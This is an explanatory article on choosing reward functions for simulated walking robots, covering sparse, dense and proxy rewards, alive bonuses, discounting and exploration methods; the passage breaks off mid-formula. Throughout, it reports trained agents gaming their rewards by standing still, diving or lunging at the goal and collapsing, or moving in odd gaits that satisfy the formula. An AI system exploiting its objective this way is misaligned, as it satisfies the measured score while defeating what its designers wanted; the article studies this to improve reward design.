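# Choosing Reward Functions for Simulated Walking Robots: Sparse, Dense and Proxy Rewards and the Loopholes Agents Exploit

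## What a reward is and how a simulated robot learns from it

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, by trial and error. After each action, the agent receives a number called the reward, and it adjusts itself to get a higher total on later attempts. A designer writes the rule that computes the reward or trains another program to compute it. This rule, called the reward function, is the main way the designer conveys the goal to the agent.

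Simulated walking robots are a standard test case for the method because attempts take few resources, a failed attempt breaks nothing, and anybody can tell from a video whether the robot is walking. Defining walking in a formula is much harder than recognizing it, so designers reward things a program can measure, such as forward speed or torso height, and the robot learns whatever behavior scores well on those measurements.

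### The bodies and the simulator

Most of this research uses the same few simulated bodies. MuJoCo, short for "Multi-Joint dynamics with Contact", is a physics engine, a program that calculates how a jointed body moves and pushes against the floor. DeepMind bought it in 2021 and released it as open source the next year, according to the Farama Foundation's *MuJoCo* page. The foundation maintains Gymnasium, a free library of training tasks, eleven of which use MuJoCo. Five of those eleven involve legs and forward movement. The figures below are the default settings in the Farama Foundation's *Hopper*, *Half Cheetah*, *Walker2D*, *Ant* and *Humanoid* pages.

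| Body | Shape | Joint commands | Numbers observed | Time per step | Main rule that ends an episode early |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | flat, one leg | 3 | 11 | 0.008 s | torso below 0.7 m or tilted more than about 11° |
| HalfCheetah | flat, one front and one back leg | 6 | 17 | 0.05 s | none |
| Walker2d | flat, two legs | 6 | 17 | 0.008 s | torso outside 0.8–2.0 m or tilted more than about 57° |
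| Ant | three-dimensional, four legs | 8 | 105 | 0.05 s | torso outside 0.2–1.0 m |
| Humanoid | three-dimensional, two legs and two arms | 17 | 348 | 0.015 s | torso outside 1.0–2.0 m |

An episode is one attempt, from reset to end, and lasts at most 1,000 steps on all five bodies. That is 8 seconds for the Hopper and 50 for the Ant. A termination is an early end triggered by a rule, usually one meant to detect a fall.

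At each step, the policy, the learned rule that controls the robot, receives an observation. For the Hopper, this is the torso's height and tilt, the angles of the three joints, and six velocities. The policy returns one torque (turning force) per joint. The physics engine applies those torques while it advances the simulation, taking four smaller steps of 0.002 seconds each for the Hopper. The reward function then compares the body's state before and after and returns a number, and the policy receives the next observation. At the start of every episode, the simulator resets the body to the same posture with a little random noise.

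By default, the observation leaves out how far the robot has travelled. The simulator reports the distance separately, so a reward function can use it. If a designer rewards the robot for reaching a line 20 metres away, the policy cannot tell whether the robot has travelled 2 metres or 19 unless the designer adds the position to the observation.

### Return and discounting

The agent learns to maximise the return, which is the sum of rewards over an episode. Most methods discount it, so that later rewards count for less. Counted from step *t*, the discounted return is

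gₜ = rₜ + γ·rₜ₊₁ + γ²·rₜ₊₂ + γ³·rₜ₊₃ + …

where r is the reward at each step and γ (gamma), the discount factor, is a number slightly below 1. The sum stops when the episode does.

The value of γ determines how much future rewards count. At γ = 0.99, a common setting, a reward 100 steps away counts for 37 per cent as much as an immediate one, and a reward 1,000 steps away for about 0.004 per cent. At γ = 0.999, a reward 1,000 steps away still counts for 37 per cent.

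The discount applies per step, so the length of a step matters too. A hundred steps are 5 seconds of an Ant's movement but less than one second of a Hopper's. The Farama Foundation's announcement of the current versions, *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments*, recommends steps of 0.01 to 0.1 seconds, since shorter steps allow finer movement but require more actions to reach a goal. A 15-second walk takes 300 actions at the Ant's step length and 1,875 at the Hopper's, so with the same γ, a reward at the end of the walk is discounted far more heavily for the Hopper.

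### How the policy improves

Walking robots usually learn by a policy-gradient method, most often a variant called PPO (proximal policy optimisation). The policy is a neural network, a formula with thousands of adjustable numbers, its parameters. For each joint the network outputs an average torque and a spread, and the command that the robot executes is a random draw from that bell curve. The randomness is what produces commands a little different from the current average, some of them better. Training then repeats a short cycle:

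1. Run the current policy for a batch of episodes and record everything.
2. For each command, add up the discounted rewards that came after it.
3. Subtract the return that the current policy collects on average from the same situation. A second network estimates this average. The difference is the command's advantage.
4. Adjust the parameters so that commands with a positive advantage become more probable and commands with a negative one less probable, in proportion to the size of the advantage.

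In symbols, with θ for the parameters, α for the step size and π(a | s) for the probability of command a in situation s, the update is

change in θ = α × average over episodes of Σₜ advantageₜ × ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

The symbol ∇ stands for the direction in which a small change to the parameters θ most quickly increases the quantity after it. *Chapter 3 Policy Gradient Methods*, a Harvard course text, derives the rule from the probability of a whole episode, which is the chance of the starting posture times the chance of each command times the chance of each physical outcome. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum in which only the command terms contain θ, so the physics terms disappear from the gradient. The method therefore needs no equations of motion. It also doesn't need a smooth reward function, so a designer can reward anything that a program can compute.

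*Part 3* of OpenAI's introductory course explains that the subtraction in step 3 reduces noise in the update, which makes learning faster and steadier. The subtraction does not bias the update. The probabilities of all possible commands add up to one, so a push of equal strength on every command cancels out on average.

Policy-gradient learning depends on differences in return. Suppose the policy collects 50 points on average from some posture. A torque that led to 52 gets an advantage of +2 and becomes more likely, and one that led to 48 gets −2 and becomes less likely. If every torque leads to the same return, whether 0 or 5,000, the advantages are all zero and give no direction in which to change the policy.

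A constant reward can make one behavior earn more than another when episodes vary in length. If all episodes last 1,000 steps, a reward of five points per step adds the same total to each and favors no behavior. If a fall ends the episode, a robot that stays up 100 steps longer collects 500 more points (before discounting). An alive bonus, a fixed reward for each step without a fall, teaches balance in this way.

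The cycle improves the robot's behaviour in small steps, and it can stop too early. According to the Harvard text, gradient methods may reach only a point where the slope is zero when the objective is as irregular as those in reinforcement learning. Such a point can be a local optimum, a behaviour that no small change improves, although a very different behaviour would earn more reward. A robot that has learned to stand still may be at a local optimum, because most small departures from standing make it fall.

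### The wish, the metric and the reward

OpenAI warns newcomers to judge progress by average return, not by the loss that a policy-gradient program minimises. But average return only measures how much reward the robot collects under the chosen reward function, so when it rises, the designer still has to check whether the robot is walking.

The designer's goal, the task metric and the training reward are easy to confuse. The goal is what the designer wants, such as a robot that walks 20 metres upright, on alternating feet, without falling. The task metric is how the designer judges the finished robot, for instance by the share of ten test episodes in which it gets past the 20-metre mark. The training reward is the number the robot learns from, perhaps forward speed minus a penalty for effort. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a comparison of automated methods for writing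 rewards, makes the same distinctions but uses the terms task objective, benchmark score and reward function.

Any two of them can differ. The study's researchers found a mismatch between the wish and the metric on HumanoidBench, a set of tasks for a simulated humanoid that come with a formula for scoring walking and crawling. Of 67 trained policies, nine reached at least three quarters of the full score, and the two raters judged all nine unnatural. Two is a very small number of raters, and both co-wrote the paper. The researchers also wrote two controllers by hand, one that hops backwards and one that rocks in place. These scored about as well as the trained policies, a result that doesn't depend on anyone's judgment of what looks natural.

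Keeping the metric apart from the reward allows an exact statement of what a designer is looking for. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, supplied it. They took the metric, which they called fitness, as given and asked which reward function would make a particular learner score highest on it. In the notation now usual, the reward design problem is

best R = arg max E[ F( A(R) ) ]

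Here R ranges over the candidate reward functions, A(R) is the policy that the learning procedure A produces when it trains on R, F is that policy's score on the task metric, and E is the average over random variation between runs. The "arg max" is the R that makes the average largest. (Singh and colleagues scored the agent's whole lifetime, early mistakes included. Work on robots normally scores only the finished policy.)

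Using the metric itself as the reward can work poorly. Singh and colleagues tested this in a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another. The metric was fitness, which rose by one point for each step on which the agent was not hungry. Water earned no fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions, letting agents learn for 75,000 steps under each. The reward that copied the metric most directly, positive when the agent was not hungry and zero otherwise, did very badly. Many rewards that also took thirst into account beat every reward based on hunger alone. The best of them gave −0.05 when the agent was hungry and thirsty and −0.01 when it was only hungry. Only a narrow range of extra penalties for thirst, around 0.04, helped, and agents with too large a reward for not being thirsty neglected to eat.

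The hint about water helps because the learner has a finite lifetime. With unlimited experience, the algorithm in this experiment would find the best policy for whatever reward it received, and the hint would add little. The best reward therefore depends on the learning algorithm and its training budget as well as on the task. The formula does not correct a bad F, however. If the metric counts a dive over the line as a success, a reward that trains diving can be optimal under the formula.

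### Sparse or dense, faithful or proxy

Reward functions differ in how often they give information and in how well they match what the designer wants. A sparse reward is the same at almost every step and changes only on a rare event, such as reaching a target. A dense reward varies at nearly every step, so it gives immediate feedback on whether the behaviour is improving. A faithful reward is highest for the behaviour the designer wants, while a proxy reward is a computable stand-in that may be highest for something else. You can see how dense a reward is by plotting it over one episode, but judging how faithful it is requires knowing what the designer wanted and asking what other behaviour could earn the same reward.

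Suppose the Humanoid must walk 20 metres. Its 1,000 steps last 15 seconds, so at a steady 1.33 metres per second, an ordinary walking pace, it reaches the finish line on the last step. The table gives the undiscounted return of four behaviours under four rewards. The alive bonus is 5 points a step, the Humanoid's default, and speed is scored in metres per second. In the last column, the robot throws itself forward at 19.5 metres, on step 975, and gets a hand over the line as the fall ends the episode.

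| Reward | Type | Walks 20 m | Stands still | Walks 10 m, then falls | Dives at 19.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One point for reaching the line on its feet | sparse, faithful | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Metres gained at each step | dense, faithful | 20 | 0 | 10 | 19.5 |
| Forward speed plus alive bonus | dense, proxy | 6,333 | 5,000 | 3,167 | 6,175 |
| One point for any body part crossing the line | sparse, proxy | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

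A reward of one point for walking to the line gives the intended behaviour the highest score. But it gives zero both to a robot that never moved and to one that covered 19 metres, so a robot early in training gets the same score for all its attempts and can't learn which were better.

A reward for metres gained gives the robot feedback at every step. These rewards add up to the distance between where it starts and where it ends, so shuffling back and forth earns nothing. But the reward matches the designer's goal most closely for the best policies, and it can rank weaker ones wrongly. If the finish line is at 20 metres, a policy that always falls at 12 metres has an average return of 12. One that reaches the line half the time and otherwise falls at the start averages 10, even though only this second policy ever finishes.

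Adding an alive bonus to the speed reward keeps it just as dense, but standing still now earns more than walking 10 metres and falling. A robot that cannot yet walk far without falling can therefore raise its return by standing still.

Because any body part can earn the point, a dive earns the same undiscounted reward as a walk. Discounting then favours the dive, which earns the point 25 steps sooner and is therefore worth about 29 per cent more at γ = 0.99.

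*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes reward design as a trade-off between rewards that are easy to optimise but poorly aligned and rewards that are well aligned but too sparse to learn from. This describes common practice fairly, but the four rewards show that the trade-off does not always hold. The any-body-part reward is both hard to learn from and poorly aligned. Metres gained avoids both faults because distance comes in small amounts that add up to the goal. Walking upright on alternating feet has no such running total, so a designer who wants a dense reward for it has to invent one.

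## Sparse rewards and the problem of rare success

If a robot gets one point only for reaching the 20-metre line, every early attempt returns zero, so a policy-gradient method has no information about how to improve the policy.

Heim, Ruppert and colleagues (2017), in *Shaping in Practice*, measured such a dead zone on a real one-legged hopper attached to a boom. Its controller had two adjustable numbers, the centre and the width of the hip's swing. The reward was average speed, or zero after a landing that could damage the hardware. The researchers tried settings across the whole range and found that only 20 per cent of it gave any reward. Learning runs that began well outside that region took steps in random directions and did not improve. A walking policy has thousands of adjustable numbers, too many to map its rewards this way.

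### How many attempts a first success takes

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the first success takes 1/p attempts on average. The chance of no success in N attempts is (1 − p)^N, or roughly e^(−pN), so after 1/p attempts there is still about a 37 per cent chance of no success. It takes about 3/p attempts to be 95 per cent sure of at least one.

For walking, p shrinks quickly because the robot has to stay up through many footsteps in a row. Suppose an untrained robot has a 50% chance of staying up through each footstep, which is probably an overestimate for a Humanoid. It would then complete ten footsteps about once in a thousand attempts, and thirty about once in a billion.

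Simulators can run a thousand attempts in very little time. In *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End*, Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2022) ran 4,096 simulated four-legged robots in parallel and gathered about 390 million steps in roughly an hour. At that rate, if each attempt lasts 1,000 steps, all 4,096 robots finish an attempt about every 38 seconds.

| Footsteps needed | Chance per attempt | Average attempts to the first success | Time with 4,096 robots |
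|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 1,024 | under 40 seconds, with about four successes |
| 20 | about 1 in a million | 1.05 million | 2 hours 40 minutes |
| 30 | about 1 in a billion | 1.07 billion | 114 days |

Under these assumptions, doubling the number of robots extends the search by one footstep. Even after a first success, the next may be almost as far off as the first was. PPO learns from each batch of attempts and then discards it, so one success among thousands of failures affects only one round of policy updates.

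### Exploration bonuses

One remedy is to change how the robot searches. The random noise in its commands mostly cancels out, so the body jitters near its starting point. Houthooft, Chen and colleagues (2016) tested this in *VIME* on a sparse version of HalfCheetah that gave a reward of +1 only when the body had moved more than five units forward. Each update used 5,000 steps, or ten attempts of 500 steps. With plain noise, the robot almost never reached the goal on this task or on two simpler ones.

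Their method adds a second reward for learning something about the physics. A separate network predicts the next state from the current state and command. It holds a bell curve over each of its parameters instead of a single value, and the width of the curve records how unsure it is. After each step, the program calculates how far the new observation shifts those curves and adds the shift to the reward:

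r′ = r + η · D_KL[ belief after the step ‖ belief before it ]

D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, and η sets the size of the bonus. Movements that lead somewhere unfamiliar earn a larger bonus than those the network already predicts well. Attempts therefore have different returns before any of them has earned the +1. With the bonus, the learner reached the goal in most cases.

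The size of the bonus, set by η, needs some care. On MountainCar, a task in which a car must rock its way out of a valley, a large η made the agent explore at the expense of the goal, and a tiny η left it exploring only through random noise. A wide range of values in between worked.

Counting visits is a simpler way to reward novelty. The agent gets a larger bonus for states it has seldom visited, for example one proportional to 1/√N after N visits. Houthooft and colleagues pointed out that plain counting fails for walkers because the Walker2d in their set-up has 26 state and command numbers, and even ten coarse bins for each would need 10²⁶ counters. SimHash, a later method, gives similar states the same code and counts how often each code occurs. According to the *Comprehensive Overview of Reward Engineering and Shaping in Advancing Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2024), SimHash found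 the sparse HalfCheetah reward but did worse there than the information bonus, and did better on a harder swimming task.

These results come from small batches on the standard HalfCheetah, where falling doesn't end the episode, so a clumsy robot can keep flopping forward. A Humanoid that tries something new usually falls over, which ends the attempt.

### Easier starts and easier tasks

Based on the table above, another option is to shorten the task. If the robot has almost no chance of reaching the line from thirty footsteps away but can easily reach it from ten, training can start it at ten.

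*Reverse Curriculum Generation for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) automates this. Training begins from states next to the goal, where random commands succeed fairly often. The program then picks the start states from which the policy succeeds sometimes but not reliably, runs a few random commands from each, and uses the states it reaches as new starts. The starts move away from the goal about as fast as the policy improves, so p never gets very small. The method needs a simulator that can place the robot in any state, including mid-stride. *Reverse Forward Curriculum Learning for Extreme Sample and Demonstration Efficiency* (2024) instead takes the start states from a few demonstrations, then widens training to ordinary starts.

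Heim and colleagues instead made the body easier to control by lightening the leg to 69 per cent of its normal load, which raised the share of settings that earned any reward from 20 to 46 per cent. The best setting for the light leg was only just inside the region that earned reward at full load, so they added an intermediate stage at 84 per cent. A successful run through all three stages typically took about ten minutes.

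Another option is to train easier skills alongside the sparse task, as in *Towards General and Autonomous Learning of Core Skills* (2020). In that work, simulated legged robots received no reward unless they came within 50 centimetres of a target one to three metres away. The agent learned basic movement skills at the same time, which brought the robot near the target often enough to earn the reward. Four- and six-legged robots learned the movement skills and the target task in about 800 episodes, and two-legged ones took about 2,000.

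Demonstrations can also replace the early search. *Learning Loco-Manipulation From SMPC Demonstrations With Sparse Offline-to-Online RL* (2026) trains legged robots with arms on strictly sparse rewards, starting from examples that a planning controller generated in simulation. The designer avoids tuning the reward but has to tune the planner to produce good examples.

### Relabelling a failure as a success elsewhere

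A robot that aims for 20 metres and stops at 3 has failed at its task, but it has shown how to get to 3 metres. Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Hindsight Experience Replay*, turned this observation into an algorithm:

1. Give the policy the goal as an extra input, so that one network learns "go to g" for many values of g.
2. Run an attempt towards some goal and store every step.
3. Store the same steps again with the goal replaced by a place the robot reached later in that attempt.
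4. Recompute the reward for the replaced goal. The copy now contains a success.
5. Train on both copies.

Swapping the goal is legitimate because the goal affects which commands the robot chooses but not the physics. The swap requires an off-policy algorithm, which can learn from old or altered records, so PPO in its usual form won't work.

The clearest test is a toy problem in which the state is a row of n bits, each action flips one bit, and the reward is −1 at every step until the row matches a target pattern. A standard algorithm solved it only up to 13 bits, which is 8,192 patterns, but with relabelling it solved 50 bits. The researchers explained that exploration bonuses don't help here because the agent already visits many different patterns, and there are too many to search.

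They then trained a simulated robot arm to push, slide and lift objects, with a reward only for success. Without relabelling, the learner solved none of the three tasks, and a count-based bonus helped only a little, and only on sliding. With relabelling, it solved all three almost perfectly. The best substitute goals were places reached later in the same attempt, with four or eight used for each stored step. Random places from earlier in training worked badly.

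Relabelling still requires the robot to change something relevant to the goal. If the arm never touches the box, every substitute goal is "leave the box where it is", and the robot learns nothing useful from the relabelled copies. A walking robot that collapses on the spot would have the same problem.

### Contrastive goal-reaching

A related method drops the reward from training altogether. It comes from *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2022) and turns goal-reaching into a matching exercise. One network converts a situation and a command into a short list of numbers, and another does the same for a goal. The score f(s, a, g) is high when the two lists are close together. Training takes a moment from a stored attempt, pairs it with a place the robot reached later in that attempt, and mixes in places from other attempts as decoys. The networks minimise

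loss = −log( e^f(s, a, true place) / Σ e^f(s, a, each candidate place) )

With 512 candidates, a network that guesses at random has a loss of log 512, about 6.2. It can start reducing this loss immediately, even if no robot has ever reached its assigned goal. The trained score reflects how likely the robot is to be at g later, with nearer moments weighted more heavily. The policy then learns to choose commands that score highly with its goal.

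In *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025) found that this method improves greatly when the networks are deeper than the two to five layers used in most earlier work. The number of steps the Humanoid spent near the goal, out of 1,000 per episode, rose from 12.6 with 4 layers to 649 with 64. In a maze where the Humanoid has to get round a wall, it rose from 3.2 to 159. Standard algorithms, including ones with relabelling, gained nothing from depth beyond four layers.

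The robot's movement also changed with network depth. With 4 layers, the Humanoid fell over or threw itself at the target, while with 16 it walked there upright. In the maze, it struggled and collapsed with 64 layers. With 256, it either folded forward and vaulted the wall or sat on top of the wall and wormed its way over.

Deeper networks help partly because they explore more widely, which makes rare successes easier to find. Wang and colleagues let one network gather all the experience and trained a deep and a shallow network on it. When the gathering network was deep, the deep learner did much better than the shallow one, but when the gathering network was shallow, both learners did badly. A good learner can't make up for states that are missing from its data. Deeper networks take longer to train, though, and the Humanoid run took 11 hours with 64 layers, compared with an hour and a half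 with 4.

Work from 2026 suggests that much of the depth was making up for weaknesses in how the networks were connected or trained. *ANCRe* (2026) rewires the connections between layers and reports 16-layer networks that match or beat 64-layer ones on the same kind of tests. In *Three Steps at a Time* (2026), networks that learn from sequences of three commands instead of single ones do about as well with 2 layers as with 16 on the hardest Ant maze.

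The method applies only to tasks that a designer can state as a place or posture to reach. This limits its use for walking, because a requirement such as "walk on alternating feet" describes how the robot should get there.

### Rewards paid at the end of an episode

Rudin and colleagues used a sparser-looking reward with ordinary PPO. Their four-legged robot had six seconds to reach a target one to five metres away, and the task reward was zero for the first five. In the last second it was

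r = 1 / (1 + d²)

where d is the distance to the target in metres. A robot that stands still four metres away earns 0.06 and one that gets within three metres earns 0.10, so unsuccessful attempts still differ in return. This is sparse in time and graded in distance, and the grading is a large part of why it can be learned.

The usual alternative rewards the robot for matching a commanded speed at every step. That penalises a robot for slowing before a jump or stopping at an edge. Under the end-of-episode reward, the robot can choose its path, speed and gait as long as it arrives on time. Penalties for torque, collisions and jerky movement apply throughout, but they no longer compete with the task at every step. The researchers compared three rewards by the hardest terrain that the robot crossed in 95 per cent of attempts:

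| Terrain | Matching a commanded speed | Distance reward at every step | Distance reward in the last second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stairs, height of step | 0.22 m | 0.20 m | 0.40 m |
| Slope | 35° | 21° | 48° |
| Gap, width | 0.15 m | 0.65 m | 1.2 m |
| Pit, depth | 0.10 m | 0.65 m | 0.95 m |

The test favoured robots trained to match a speed, because they passed even if they crashed after four metres. The every-step distance reward got no separate tuning, so the comparison may be a little unfair to it, but tuning does not easily explain the results on the gap and the pit. The robot has to gather speed for the gap, and it climbs out of the pit on its knees. Its gait also changed from a trot to an uneven three-phase step that used less effort at low speeds.

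The freedom caused problems, and most of the fixes were extra rewards. Discounting encouraged the robot to put off effort, because at γ = 0.99 effort spent 200 steps later counts for only 13 per cent as much. The robot learned to wait and then sprint, so the researchers added a penalty for standing still far from the target. They also rewarded it for moving towards the target to get learning started, and removed that reward once the task reward reached half its maximum. Training was less stable than with speed matching, and a change of random seed could ruin a run. Each trained robot also walked in only one direction, which varied from run to run, and turned round when it had to go the other way.

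### Are sparse rewards safer?

Designers often prefer sparse rewards because they contain fewer hints for a robot to exploit. There is something to this. When Andrychowicz and colleagues replaced their success reward with several simple ones based on distance, the arm failed all three tasks, with or without relabelling. In some runs it learned not to touch the box at all, since a clumsy push cost reward and leaving the box alone didn't. A sparse reward can't cause that particular failure. (Some dense hints avoid it too: those built from potential functions leave the best behaviour unchanged.)

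A sparse reward covers only the moment of success, so a robot can earn it by arriving in ways the designer doesn't want. Nguimatsia Tiofack, Le Hellard and colleagues (2026), in *Survival Reinforcement Learning*, trained a Humanoid to reach a goal in as few steps as possible. With 32 layers, it reached the goal in 100 per cent of attempts, but it lunged at full speed, collapsed on arrival and spent almost no time at the goal. This is the best behaviour under a reward of −1 per step until arrival, because a lunge that takes 100 steps scores −100 and a careful walk that takes 300 scores −300. Rudin and colleagues anticipated the same problem. If the robot is rewarded only during a window at the end and that window is too short, it learns to jump or lean at the target in the last instant.

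*Arrive and Survive* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026) explains why relabelling makes this worse. Contrastive training draws its matching places from the steps before the fall and gives every attempt equal weight, however short it was. The correct weight for an attempt in which the robot falls after L more steps is 1 − γ^L. At γ = 0.99, that is 0.10 for a fall after 10 steps and 0.99 for one after 500, so an attempt 10 steps from a fall counts for about ten times what it should. Early in training, nearly all attempts end quickly in a fall, and the learner keeps reinforcing them.

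Both groups found fixes that keep the reward sparse. Nguimatsia Tiofack and colleagues redefined success as staying at the goal for 32 steps in a row. The Humanoid then slowed down as it approached and spent nearly 600 of 1,000 steps there. Li and colleagues restored the missing weight, using only a one-bit signal for a fall. On a version with a slippery floor and weaker joints, the Humanoid's time at the goal rose from 22 steps to 266, and the Ant's from 277 to 684.

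Researchers can stop an agent from flinging itself at the target because a program can check whether it stays there and doesn't fall. Style is harder to correct, and the Humanoid that wormed its way over the wall satisfied its reward completely. When researchers want a policy for a physical robot, they tend to put the dense terms back. Rudin and colleagues needed five movement penalties, and a follow-up, *Learning Diverse Skills for Local Navigation under Multi-constraint Optimality* (2023), added terms for facing the target, moving towards it and keeping the joints near a default posture. *Motion Priors Reimagined* (2025) describes extensive shaping as generally necessary for smooth motion under position rewards, and takes the gait from animal recordings instead. In *S-BFM* (2026), a full-size humanoid receives only target postures, places and arrival times, and the movement between them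 comes from training on real human motion.

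## The terms of a dense walking reward

A dense walking reward is usually a weighted sum of terms, one or two for progress and the others for balance, effort and style. The weights matter as much as the choice of terms. Gymnasium's default Humanoid reward, which has only four terms, is a simple example.

### The Humanoid reward in numbers

In the Farama Foundation's current version, the reward at each step is

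r = 5 + 1.25 · v − 0.1 · ‖a‖² − contact cost

Here v is the forward speed of the centre of mass in metres per second, and ‖a‖² is the sum of the 17 squared joint torques the policy commands. The contact cost is a very small multiple of the squared external forces on the body. The 5 is the alive bonus, which the robot gets until its torso height leaves the range of 1 to 2 metres and the episode ends.

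The penalty for effort is small. Each command lies between −0.4 and 0.4, so a robot that pushes every joint to its limit loses only 0.27 points a step. The alive bonus, which the robot earns for not having fallen, is 5 points a step, as much as it would earn for moving forward at 4 metres per second. At an ordinary walking pace of 1.33 metres per second, it earns 1.67 points a step for its speed.

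The table gives the return of four behaviours, ignoring the two costs. A full episode is 1,000 steps of 0.015 seconds.

| Behaviour | Distance | No discount | γ = 0.999 | γ = 0.99 | No discount, no alive bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stands still | 0 m | 5,000 | 3,162 | 500 | 0 |
| Walks at 1 m/s | 15 m | 6,250 | 3,952 | 625 | 1,250 |
| Runs at 3 m/s, falls at step 200 | 9 m | 1,750 | 1,587 | 758 | 750 |
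| Runs at 3 m/s, falls at step 50 | 2.25 m | 438 | 427 | 346 | 188 |

Without discounting, standing still earns almost three times as much as covering 9 metres and then falling. The runner earns 8.75 points per time step, so it has to stay upright for 572 time steps, or 8.6 seconds, to earn more than a robot that never moves.

Discounting changes how these behaviours rank. At γ = 0.99, a runner that stays up for 85 steps, or 1.3 seconds, earns more than a robot that stands for the full episode. The run that ends in a fall at step 200 also earns more than the complete 15-metre walk. At γ = 0.999, the runner needs 449 steps to earn more than the standing robot.

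A robot early in training falls much sooner than that. If it lurches forward and falls at step 50, it gets 346 points at γ = 0.99, less than it would get for standing. Most small departures from standing end in an early fall, so standing still is a local optimum.

### Robots that learn to stand

Mania, Guy and Recht (2018), in *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, ran into this problem with a deliberately simple learner. Their policy used no neural network and computed each torque as a weighted sum of the observations. The program added a random change to all the weights and ran an episode, then subtracted the same change and ran another. It moved the weights towards whichever version scored better, averaging over many random changes. On the bodies with an alive bonus, the search found policies that stood still for a thousand steps.

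The researchers argued that the bonus discourages the early falls a learner has to go through before it can walk. They subtracted the bonus during training and restored it only for scoring. Without it, standing still earns nothing and the run that falls at step 50 earns 188 (last column of the table), so a clumsy step forward is an improvement. Their best Humanoid policies reached average returns above 11,500, the highest in the literature at the time.

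Without the bonus, the robots moved, but some moved strangely. When Mania and colleagues repeated the training with 100 random seeds, some Humanoids hopped on one leg, walked backwards or travelled in a swirling motion. The reward is for forward displacement and torso height, which all of these gaits achieve.

They also objected to how other researchers scored the Humanoid. Papers commonly reported how many episodes a method needed to reach a threshold score, and published thresholds included 2,500 and 5,280. A robot that stands still passes the lower one. The higher one needs an average speed of only 0.22 metres per second under the formula above, or 3.4 metres in 15 seconds. They used 6,000, which needs 0.8 metres per second.

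In *Learning to Locomote*, Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020) trained a two-legged Walker2D with survival bonuses of 0, 1 and 5 points per timestep, ten runs each, and scored all the policies without the bonus. A bonus of 1 worked far better than the other two. With a bonus of 5, the robot balanced and never took a step. With no bonus, it learned to fall forward, because the short burst of speed was the easiest reward to get.

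Removing the bonus helped Mania and colleagues but ruined the result for Reda and colleagues, most likely because they used different learning algorithms. Mania and colleagues used random search, which keeps the policy fixed for a whole episode and adds no noise to its commands, so the robot can easily hold a steady posture. Reda and colleagues used TD3, which explores by adding noise to each command, and a robot that twitches at random needs some reward for staying up. Mania and colleagues guessed that the benchmark's designers had added the bonus for noisy learners like this. Singh and colleagues likewise found in their grid world that the best reward depended on the learner as well as the task.

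The alive bonus has no standard size. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (2015), an early success with a simulated 3D biped, used 0.2 points a step alongside one point per metre per second of speed. *Emergence of Locomotion Behaviours in Rich Environments* (Heess, TB and colleagues, 2017) used 0.02 for its humanoid. The bonus is equivalent to 0.02 metres per second of forward speed in one humanoid reward and 4 metres per second in another.

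### When the episode ends

A fall ends the episode, and the robot earns nothing afterwards. This punishes the robot only if the remaining steps would have earned a positive total reward. If the penalties for effort and impact outweigh the rewards for progress, each further step loses points and the best policy is to fall over at once. The 2015 biped reward included its constant 0.2 to stop the robot from learning to end its episodes as fast as possible.

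The alive bonus and the termination rule can be combined into a single quantity. A robot that receives b points a step and falls after T steps collects

b · (1 − γᵀ) / (1 − γ) = b / (1 − γ) − γᵀ · b / (1 − γ)

The term b / (1 − γ) is the same for every robot, so it doesn't affect learning. The remainder is a penalty of the same size, applied when the robot falls. For the Humanoid, this penalty is 500 points at γ = 0.99 and 5,000 at γ = 0.999. Raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 so that the robot plans further ahead therefore makes the penalty for falling ten times as large, while a one-second lurch forward earns about the same as before.

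Designers can also penalize a fall directly. In *Learning agile and dynamic motor skills for legged robots* (2019), a four-legged robot called ANYmal receives a penalty of 1 when its body hits the ground or a joint exceeds its limit. The researchers kept this penalty fixed and tuned the other terms, because only the ratios between terms affect the result.

The length of a step can change those ratios. mjlab's *Rewards* page, which documents a current robot-training library, lists both an alive bonus and a termination penalty among its standard terms. By default, the library multiplies every term by the duration of the step, so that a robot controlled 50 times a second collects the same total as one controlled 200 times a second. This works for terms that apply at every step, but a termination penalty applies only once per fall. At the faster rate the penalty is a quarter of the size, and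 the designer has to raise its weight to compensate.

Episodes also end when time runs out, and a learner shouldn't treat that as a fall. The policy usually doesn't receive the time remaining as an input, so it can't predict when a time-out will cut off its future reward. The standard correction, called bootstrapping, adds the learner's estimate of future reward at the cut-off. Reda and colleagues found large improvements from it, especially on the Ant and the HalfCheetah, which often reach the time limit. Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured a gain of roughly 10 to 20 per cent in total reward for a four-legged robot.

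The correction also makes standing more attractive. With bootstrapping, the value of standing is calculated as if the Humanoid could stand forever, which raises it from 3,162 points to 5,000 at γ = 0.999. The runner from the table then has to stay up for 847 steps instead of 449 to beat standing.

Reda and colleagues found that other settings, which designers don't usually think of as part of the reward, also affect whether a robot gets stuck:

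- **What the policy commands.** Many robots receive target joint angles, and a simple controller turns these into torques. One constant set of angles is enough to hold a standing pose, so the learner finds the standing optimum more easily than it does with torques. Training first from a wide range of starting postures, then from the usual one, got round the problem.
- **Starting posture.** A Walker2D that always started from nearly the same posture scored 2,459. The same policy scored 10 when it started from widely varied postures. A policy that had trained on the varied postures scored 585 there, so the wider range gave a more robust robot and a much harder learning problem.
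- **Strength.** Earlier experiments that they describe found that weaker motors made the learner more likely to get stuck, and that below some limit it never walked.

They ran these tests on simple benchmark bodies with one algorithm, and they warned that other algorithms may respond differently.

### Matching a commanded speed

The Humanoid reward has no upper limit on speed, so faster is always better. A robot that people steer needs to move at the speed they ask for, and sometimes to stop. Most rewards for physical robots therefore score the difference between the commanded and the actual velocity. Rudin and colleagues' 2021 reward used

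φ = exp( −error² / 0.25 )

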